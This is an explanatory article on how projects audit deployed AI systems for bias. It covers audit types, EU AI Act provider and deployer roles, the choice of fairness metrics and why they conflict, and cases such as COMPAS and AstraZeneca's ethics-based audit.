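# Auditing deployed AI systems for bias: how fairness projects test systems against ethical principles

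## What is a fairness audit of an AI system?

A fairness audit is a structured examination of an AI system that checks how the system treats different groups of people against a stated standard of fairness and documents the result. Employers use AI to sort CVs, lenders use it to score credit applicants, and public agencies use it to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, classes CV sorting and credit scoring as high-risk uses of AI. It also notes that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. An audit partly overcomes this difficulty by examining many decisions together.

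A system can have high overall accuracy and still be unfair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's profit but rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect decades in which banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

Social scientists began running audit studies in the 1960s to check whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces AI audits back to these studies and names the airline booking system SABRE as one of the earliest cases. American Airlines developed SABRE in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation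 in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

### Audits, model tests, impact assessments and certificates

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which collects 341 academic audit studies, uses a narrower definition. An audit must assess a concrete target, usually a system in use or a close stand-in for one. The assessors must be separate from the engineers who built the system, or at least follow a separate process. They must measure the system against explicit expectations, with the aim of holding somebody accountable for the result. This definition excluded many papers that study fairness in the abstract, along with studies of models that researchers had trained only as illustrations.

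A fairness audit involves more than a routine model test. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" for the test itself and "audit" for the formal, organised process around it. A developer who compares error rates for men and women in a quick check before a release has run an evaluation. In the four-stage scheme that Birhane and colleagues follow, auditors identify what harm to look for and who might suffer it, set a standard, measure the system against it, and report the result to people who can act on it. The standard may be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that calls for scrutiny when one group's success rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's.

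An impact assessment is broader and more speculative than a fairness audit. ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes it in ISO/IEC 42005 as a way for organisations to understand how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society. Organisations can do this before launch, when they have only forecasts, or afterwards; *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) calls the first a risk assessment and the second an impact evaluation. Most proposals leave the work to the organisation itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from assessments by their outcome, because an external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that outsiders can use. That requirement is too strict for much of the work that people call auditing, since a newspaper can document a disparity without passing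 or failing the system, but an audit does have to produce a finding of some kind.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning its procedures for handling risk, data and responsibility. A company can hold such a certificate even if nobody has compared how one of its products treats women and men. Terminology adds to the confusion. ISO uses "audit" for processes and "evaluate" for products, as *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out, while most writers on AI fairness speak of auditing the product. The EU's AI Act adds the term "conformity assessment" for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can sometimes do this alone. In other cases it is done by a notified body,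 an outside organisation that a member state has designated.

### Who builds, who uses and who examines

The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers, which are legally defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has another party develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants for cashier jobs is a deployer. A city that builds a model and runs it on its residents' benefit claims is both a provider and a deployer.

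Auditors need to distinguish a system's provider from its deployer because either can introduce unfairness. With a hiring tool, the provider chooses the training data, while the deployer chooses the cut-off score, which vacancies to use the tool for, and what staff do with the output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, notes that harmful bias can also result from deployers' actions, and it extends to deployers a narrow permission to process sensitive personal data to detect that bias.

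Audits also differ by who performs them. In an internal audit, the organisation examines its own system. Outsiders seldom hear the result, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, records one exception. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a commissioned audit, the provider or deployer hires someone else. For example, the researchers Wilson and Mislove worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and examined its code. An independent auditor has no contract with the organisation it examines. The best-known independent audit is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white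 ones.

Publications use conflicting names for these arrangements. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including a hired consultancy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired consultancy "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors the organisation did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party" for a contractor, while *Pragmatic auditing* also uses it for a colleague from another team or a customer. The choice of label matters because the labels carry prestige. When pymetrics marketed its audit as "third-party", many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. Because usage varies, readers should check who paid for any audit described as "external".

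Researchers also disagree about whether independent investigators perform audits at all. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but says their work is "not conventionally considered audits". Metaxa uses the term in almost the opposite way, to mean probing an AI system from outside, typically without its owner's consent. In a financial audit, by contrast, the company must hand over its books. Both usages separate work that belongs together. Amazon's reviewers and ProPublica's reporters had very different levels of access, but each checked a particular system for a particular kind of unfairness and reached a finding.

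### Protected groups and two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that the law forbids as a basis for discrimination. Common examples are sex, ethnic origin, age, disability and religion, though the list varies by country and by area of life, such as employment or housing.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A hiring tool that deducts points from applicants over 50 discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A tool that deducts points for a long career break will mark down more women than men, even if it has no record of anyone's sex. The law generally allows such a rule if the organisation can justify it, for example by showing that the job requires it. The rough American equivalents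 of these European terms are "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact".

A system can still be biased after the protected characteristic is deleted from its data, because other information can act as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the data do not record, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. A system can also produce a gap between men and women while treating equally qualified people alike. Ferrara points out that a ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be a legitimate requirement for the job. A model can even apply different rules to different groups without producing a gap, if it favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. A statistical gap therefore gives a court or regulator a reason to investigate, but rarely settles whether the system is biased.

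### The four outcomes and the rates that auditors read from them

Most fairness measurements start from a table with four cells. Suppose a welfare agency uses a system that flags benefit claims for investigation because they may contain an error. It processes 100 claims, and 20 of them contain an error.

| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 12 correctly flagged | 4 wrongly flagged | 16 |
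| System passes the claim | 8 wrongly passed | 76 correctly passed | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision. Here that means avoiding an investigation, so the rate is 84 out of 100, or 84%. In hiring, where a flag may mark someone for an interview, the flag is the favourable decision and the same table would give 16%. The true positive rate is the share of incorrect claims that the system flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags (4 of 80, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that contain an error (12 of 16, or 75%).

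The figures differ so much because each has a different denominator. An honest claimant has most reason to worry about the false positive rate, while precision matters to a caseworker who opens flagged files all day. The bottom row also shows the base rate, which is the share of claims that contain an error, whether or not the system flags them. Here it is 20%.

In a fairness audit, auditors draw up this table for each group and compare the results. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned the false positive rate. The developer replied with a different measure, on which the tool treated the groups alike. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has chosen the criterion first.

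The table also assumes that someone knows the truth about every claim. In practice the agency has only a label, which is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, such as an inspector's finding of an error. Inspectors make mistakes, and they may never review the claims that the system passed. If they don't, the figure of 8 is a guess.

### Why a system in use differs from a model on a test set

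Developers usually test a model on a test set, which consists of past cases that they kept out of its training. The AI Act's definition of testing data follows this practice and refers to checks made before a system reaches the market. A deployed system includes the model and the staff, rules and data around it, and it is used on people who were not in the test set.

After deployment, the applicants may differ from those in the test data. A model tested on one city's claims may be used in another city with a younger population, or on a new kind of claim after the law changes. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system's output, and that a model seldom works alone, so a fault can lie in how the organisation collects data or connects one program to the next, where no test of the model would find it.

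Staff discretion alone can create a gap between groups that a test of the model would miss. Suppose the welfare system flags 16 claims out of 100 in each of two groups. Caseworkers then dismiss 8 of the flags in the first group and only 2 in the second, so the agency investigates 8 people from one group and 14 from the other. Careful staff could also correct a model that flags one group too often. *Who Audits the Auditors?* summarises a study in which Veale and colleagues interviewed public-sector practitioners in 2018. The practitioners named human discretion and shifting data among their main difficulties in making machine learning fair.

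### How fairness becomes a goal, and where the evidence comes from

Projects come to include fairness as a stated goal in several ways. A research funder may ask for bias detection in a call for proposals, so every applicant promises it. A city may adopt a policy that its algorithms must not discriminate, and a company may publish principles that include fairness. Sometimes the goal comes from a legal dispute. Metaxa recalls a call from a human rights lawyer who was negotiating a settlement with a large social media platform, whose content filters allegedly discriminated against some groups of users. The platform maintained that it could neither reduce the bias nor track any improvement. Metaxa told the lawyer that it could do both, and described the evaluations he should ask the company to provide over time. A settlement like this can specify what to measure, but published principles usually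 only name fairness as a goal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI made "diversity, non-discrimination, and fairness" one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. Whoever applies a requirement worded that broadly still has to choose the groups, rates and thresholds.

Auditors can first examine the system's own records, the logs of scores and decisions that show what happened to real people. They can also test the system from outside, without the owner's cooperation, by submitting inputs and studying the outputs. Metaxa's group did this when it collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about US abortion law. In a controlled test environment, auditors can run the system on prepared data without affecting anyone. Wilson and Mislove tested pymetrics this way, using deliberately biased data. Auditors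 can also use documents and interviews to learn what the organisation intended and how its staff use the output. The consultancy ORCAA relied on both when it audited HireVue, another company that screens job candidates.

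## How does a project turn an ethical principle into a test?

Auditors turn an ethical principle into a test by replacing it with a narrower statement that measurements could prove wrong. A project usually starts from a principle, derives a claim about a particular system, picks an indicator that would show whether the claim holds, sets a tolerance for it, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Each step involves a value judgement, even the ones that look purely statistical.

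### A worked example for a CV-screening tool

A supermarket chain, for example, might buy a tool that screens CVs for cashier jobs and either forwards each one to a recruiter or rejects it. The chain has promised to treat applicants fairly and wants to know whether the tool treats them fairly. The table shows one way to build the test, with a reasonable alternative at each step.

| Step | What the chain decides | A reasonable alternative |
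|---|---|---|
| Principle | We treat applicants fairly | We also make up for past exclusion |
| Claim | The tool forwards qualified women about as often as qualified men | The tool forwards women about as often as men, qualified or not |
| Indicator | True positive rate for each sex, with two recruiters judging who is qualified | The same rate, with past hiring decisions showing who is qualified |
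| Tolerance | A gap of at most 5 percentage points | A ratio of at least 0.8, borrowed from the four-fifths rule |
| Evidence | Last year's CVs from 400 qualified women and 400 qualified men | Invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name |
| Verdict | The tool fails unless the evidence shows that the gap is within the tolerance | The tool passes unless the evidence shows that the gap exceeds the tolerance |

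The claim is much narrower than the principle. It covers sex but not age, disability or ethnic origin, and it doesn't cover whether rejected applicants can get an explanation, which many people would count as part of fair treatment. It also assumes one definition of equal treatment. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives an example with 100 applicants from each of two groups, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that forwards equal shares of both groups might pick 30 from each, while a tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group would pick 40 from the first and 16 from the second.

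The choice of indicator can also hide unfairness. Suppose the two recruiters treat a long career break as a sign that someone is unqualified. The comparison then leaves out many women with breaks, and the tool can reject all of them without lowering its true positive rate for women.

The last three steps interact. Suppose the tool forwards 328 of the 400 qualified men (82%) and 300 of the 400 qualified women (75%). The gap is 7 points, which is more than the chain allows. But the 800 CVs are only a sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who applied, runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be within the tolerance or well above it. The tool therefore fails if the chain has to show that it is acceptable, but passes if critics have to show that it is unacceptable. With ten times as many CVs and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to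 between 5.2 and 8.8 points, and the tool would fail under both rules.

The tool would comfortably pass under the alternative tolerance, which uses a ratio, because the women's rate is 0.91 of the men's. Both tolerances are defensible, so the chain needs to choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise it can see the 7-point gap and then choose the ratio because the tool passes.

Projects can choose from many existing indicators. Rismani and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, collected 791 evaluation measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. In a related analysis, *Measuring What Matters*, they found that most measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and that most examine a model or its output. Few cover the interaction between a model and the people and organisation around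 it. Many also lack guidance on what result is good enough, so a project can often borrow an indicator but must set its own tolerance. The collection covers measures proposed in research papers, which may differ from those companies use.

### Ethics-based auditing

A test like the supermarket's can form part of an ethics-based audit. *Ethics‑Based Auditing of Automated Decision‑Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. Publishing a code of conduct does not count as such an audit, because it does not show that the organisation follows the code. The audit concerns what the organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law.

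Mökander and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of audit. In a functionality audit of the CV tool, auditors would ask why it rewards unbroken employment. In a code audit they would read the source code, and in an impact audit they would count who gets rejected and consider how much harm this does. Mökander and colleagues also list seven criteria for a good procedure. Several concern what happens after the measurement: someone must be responsible for each decision, misconduct should lead to proportionate sanctions, monitoring should continue while the system is in use, and the findings should feed into its redesign. They describe the criteria as aspirational and doubt that any procedure will meet all seven at once.

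The organisation chooses the principles for the audit. Mökander and colleagues care less about which definition of fairness it picks than about whether it publicly states and justifies its choice. The method can therefore be used in many countries and industries, but an organisation with undemanding principles can pass. Mökander and colleagues accept this, noting that an ethics-based audit is not good in itself and cannot guarantee good results.

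It also describes other limits. Auditors can check whether an organisation follows a policy, but they cannot settle which of two conflicting values should come first. Developers who update a system every few weeks may change it soon after an audit. The audited company may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. Auditors may also lack access or data. If they don't know which applicants belong to a protected group, they cannot tell whether the system disadvantages that group.

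### What happened at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics‑based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. The company, which employed more than 76,000 people, had published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021, a professional services firm examined how far the company had adopted these principles. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

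The auditors reviewed the company's overall rules for AI, then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not examine source code, data sets or model outputs. This surprised some staff, one of whom remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, but it did not measure whether any of the company's systems treated women and men differently. Mökander and Floridi argue that this approach requires less access to confidential material and can improve how the company builds future systems. They accept that it cannot establish a self-learning system's effects over time.

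AstraZeneca's staff had trouble agreeing on what counted as AI. The internal audit team worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company eventually listed examples instead of settling on one precise definition. The rules covered an automated test that helps assign patients to arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis. The examples helped individual managers but did not produce a full inventory of AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to suggest projects to examine, which gave the company some influence over the evidence.

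Standards also varied between units. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. AstraZeneca let each business area develop its own procedures within the common principles, so the auditors checked them in different ways. The company's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, but neither its staff nor the auditors could fully see what data outside suppliers had used. If a company applies its principles less strictly to suppliers' systems than to its own, its riskier projects may move to suppliers.

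The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi found that the audit was most useful when the auditors and the company's experts argued over how to measure qualities like fairness. The approaching audit also prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. The study has weaknesses as evidence because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship and the researchers did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

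### Three ready-made procedures

The European Commission's expert group on AI derived the seven requirements in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In 2020, the group published an assessment list that breaks each requirement into questions that an organisation's staff answer about their own system. On fairness, staff answer whether they considered other definitions before choosing theirs, whether they consulted the communities affected, and whether they have a way to measure fairness under the definition they chose. The list sets no pass mark, so the supermarket chain could truthfully answer that it measures fairness whether its gap was 1 point or 30.

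*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out a more formal procedure, designed around the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Organisations use it to review a system in five stages (design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement) and produce up to three documents. An internal review protocol, which stays confidential, records how staff handled each stage. A summary datasheet contains the information that providers would submit to a public EU database, and an external scorecard gives customers and other outsiders an overview of the system's purpose, values, data and governance. A later auditor can check more in the protocol than in a list of answers. But outsiders see only the datasheet and scorecard, and the organisation still chooses the values it reviews the system against. Lawmakers changed the AI Act considerably before adopting it in 2024, so anyone who uses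 capAI today has to compare it with the final text.

In Z-Inspection, a team of outside experts first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees with the organisation on what to examine. The experts then work through realistic situations in which people use the system, and describe any ethical problems in their own words before linking them to the principles and requirements in the EU guidelines. Finally, they make recommendations, including on how to handle conflicts between values.

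*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Zicari and colleagues applied this process to software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The team included doctors, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. On recorded calls, the software had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, but with more false alarms. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts recognised about 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 91% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The team therefore had to look beyond the software's accuracy on recordings and consider how dispatchers respond to an alert and whether they have reason to trust it. One of its fairness concerns was that the software might work less well for callers who do not speak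 fluent Danish.

Z-Inspection is the most likely of the three procedures to uncover a problem that nobody anticipated. An outside team inspecting the CV tool might notice that recruiters at one store ignore forwarded applicants who live far away. However, Z-Inspection takes many experts a long time, and a different team might reach different conclusions. A small company can afford the assessment list, but the list depends on staff being honest about their own work. None of the three procedures sets a limit on how large a gap the supermarket chain may tolerate.

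### Rating the risk to each right

Before designing a test, a project has to decide which possible harms matter most. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department published the note as advice, with a notice that it is not official EU guidance. It still affects applicants because, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), under its checklist, reviewers of funding proposals should ask for a rights assessment if one is missing.

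Assessors start by identifying which rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights a system could affect. For each right separately, they judge the likelihood of harm by how probable it is and how many people it could reach, and its severity by how grave it would be and how hard it would be to put right. They then rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. They do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

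The CV tool shows why averaging risks across rights would be a mistake. Suppose the assessors rate the risk to non-discrimination as very high, and the risks to privacy, data protection and freedom of expression as low. If they scored the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average would be 1.75, below medium. The tool would look fairly safe even though it probably discriminates, and storing a rejected applicant's CV securely does not make up for discriminating against her. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) argues that a composite index also conflicts with the way the law approaches rights.

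A similar problem can arise when assessors score risks to a single right by multiplying probability by severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a very grave but very improbable harm would then receive a low score, although the AI Act treats some impacts as unacceptable however unlikely they are. The paper therefore recommends prioritizing severity, but argues that measuring risk is compatible with protecting fundamental rights.

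Verbal ratings still depend heavily on judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether wrongful rejection for a cashier job is a medium or a high harm, and Mantelero's note warns applicants that reviewers may assess very similar projects differently.

From December 2027, some deployers will be legally required to carry out a related assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on a draft questionnaire that these deployers will have to complete. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, contributed to the draft and has called for clear and consistent guidance on such assessments. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that deployers will be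 tempted to reduce the assessment to a checklist.

### The draft European standard on bias

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18283, that covers most of the steps between a principle and a verdict. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project notice from the German standards body DIN, dates the draft to November 2026 and describes it as a set of concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether from data or an algorithm's design. The standard includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under this wording, what counts as bias depends partly on what the companies wrote in that specification.

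Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, providers would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, they would choose a metric and justify the choice. They would then set their error tolerances before testing and record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

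Under the draft, providers would also have to prove that a system is acceptable. The tool in the supermarket example would then fail, because an interval from 1 to 13 points does not show that the gap is within 5 points. But the provider could still have chosen the ratio of 0.8 in advance if it justified the choice, and the same tool would then have passed.

Providers would have to test the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. The CV tool's provider would check which applicants the tool forwards but might never learn which ones recruiters interview. Napolitano's main criticism is that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so rejected applicants cannot find out which definition of fairness the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also called for more openness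 about how standards bodies develop the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Are principles too vague to fail?

Some critics doubt that an organisation can ever fail a test of a principle as vague as fairness, because almost any result fits some interpretation of it. Mökander and colleagues take this worry seriously and describe "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles that justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is. Even an organisation with good intentions can adopt a principle that is hard to break. Part of AstraZeneca's fairness principle commits the company to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", so a team that tries to find inclusive data, fails and uses poor data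 anyway has arguably kept the commitment.

The best reply is that auditors test the claim, not the principle itself. The supermarket's claim about qualified women and men, with its 5-point tolerance, can turn out to be false, and in the example it does. Even a vague principle has clear violations. People may disagree about whether a tool should penalise career breaks, but few would call it fair to deduct points from cashier applicants for being over 50.

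This reply only partly succeeds, because an organisation can choose a claim that it expects to pass. Fixing the claim and tolerance in advance prevents it from adjusting them to the results, but it may already have a good idea of the results. Mökander and colleagues would have the organisation justify its choice publicly. Outsiders can then compare the claim with the principle and object if the claim is too narrow. The supermarket chain promised to treat applicants fairly but tested only for differences between women and men. An applicant over 50 can reasonably object that the promise covered age too. She could not make that argument if the chain had promised only to treat the sexes equally.

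## Which measure of unfairness should an audit use?

The best measure for an audit depends on how the decision affects people, which mistakes hurt them, and how much the auditors trust the records used to judge which decisions were correct. The common measures usually conflict when groups have different base rates, so auditors cannot avoid choosing by requiring a system to satisfy them all.

### Six common measures

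In the CV-screening example, the n applicants from one group fall into four kinds: qualified people the tool forwards (true positives, TP), unqualified people it forwards (false positives, FP), qualified people it rejects (false negatives, FN) and unqualified people it rejects (true negatives, TN). An auditor calculates one of these quantities for each group and compares the results.

| Measure | Quantity to compare | Data needed besides group membership |
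|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) / n | Decisions |
| Equal true positive rates | TP / (TP + FN) | Decisions, and who was qualified, including among the rejected |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | Decisions, and who was unqualified, including among the rejected |
| Equal precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Who was qualified among those forwarded |
| Calibration | Share of people with score s who are qualified, for every s | Scores, and who was qualified at each score |
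| Conditional demographic disparity | Group's share of the rejected minus its share of the forwarded, averaged over comparable applicants | Decisions, and the factor that makes applicants comparable |

Equal selection rates reflect the idea that opportunities should go to each group in proportion to its size. The measure needs little data because auditors don't have to establish who was qualified. But because it ignores qualifications, a tool can satisfy it while choosing carefully among men and at random among women.

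Equal true positive rates reflect the principle that qualified people deserve the same chance whatever their group. Equal false positive rates matter most when a flag does harm, as in a fraud investigation, because innocent people in each group should face the same risk of wrongful suspicion. Both measures require facts that organisations often lack. For example, an employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

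Equal precision means that a positive decision is equally reliable for every group. If 80% of the men a tool forwards to recruiters are qualified but only 60% of the women are, recruiters have a reason to trust its recommendations of women less. Calibration means that each score is equally reliable for every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that without calibration, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains. Even if scores are equally reliable for two groups, precision will differ if one group's scores cluster just above the cut-off and the other's lie far above it.

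Conditional demographic disparity allows for a legitimate reason why one group succeeds less often. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for warehouse jobs, and a hiring tool forwards half of each group. Another 20 men and 80 women apply for office jobs, and the tool forwards a tenth of each group. Overall, it forwards 42% of the men and 18% of the women. Women make up 59% of the rejected applicants but 30% of the forwarded ones, a disparity of 29 points. Within each type of job, the disparity is zero. The conditional demographic disparity is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of applicants, so it is also zero.

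This measure is based on the idea that people in comparable situations should do equally well, but somebody has to decide what makes them comparable. If the employer steers women towards office jobs, comparing applicants within each job hides that discrimination. Ferrara proposes a related test for rankings, which removes the influence of legitimate features and then checks whether a person's rank still depends on a protected characteristic.

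### Why the measures conflict

A short calculation links four of the quantities. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its precision. Out of n people, p × n have the property that the system looks for, and the system correctly flags TPR × p × n of them. It also wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × n of the others. Because precision is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore:

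FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity that Chouldechova published in an equivalent form:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them, so different base rates produce different false positive rates. The table shows this for two groups of applicants, with a tool whose precision and true positive rate are both 0.8.

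| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants forwarded | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants forwarded | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

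The tool finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and its choices are equally reliable. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and the impact ratio is 20/50, or 0.4.

Changing the tool to close one gap creates another. If it forwarded only 25 unqualified people from group A, both groups would have a false positive rate of 5%, but precision would rise to 94% in group A and stay at 80% in group B. If it forwarded 350 people from each group to equalise the selection rates, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, because the group has only 200 qualified members.

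The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision, it also disappears when the system never flags anyone wrongly and misses the same share of qualified people in each group, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They required the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required people with the property to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people without it, because people who behave alike have done nothing to deserve different scores. All three requirements can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

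If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose that in both groups, people with the property have an average score of y and people without it have an average score of x. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

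Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can nearly meet all the requirements only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. Their result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with judges would not remove the conflict. However, small differences in base rates cause only small conflicts. With base rates of 22% and 20%, the tool in the table would have false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would call unfair. An organisation that says a large gap is mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to show that its base rates differ enough to explain it.

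### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS made this conflict famous in 2016. Its reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, then matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the analysis treated scores of 5 or more, which the tool labels medium or high risk, as predictions of reoffending.

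| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that precision was the right measure and that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race.

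ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they were answering different questions. ProPublica asked what share of people who did not reoffend had received a high score, and Northpointe asked what share of people with a high score went on to reoffend.

Across all defendants, COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a true positive rate of 63%. If it had achieved those figures for both groups, their false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, according to the identity. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for around 16 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

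Equal precision does not show that the tool was fair, because it could reflect biased policing. The base rates count arrests, and some people offend without being caught. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in offending and make high scores for Black defendants look more accurate than they are.

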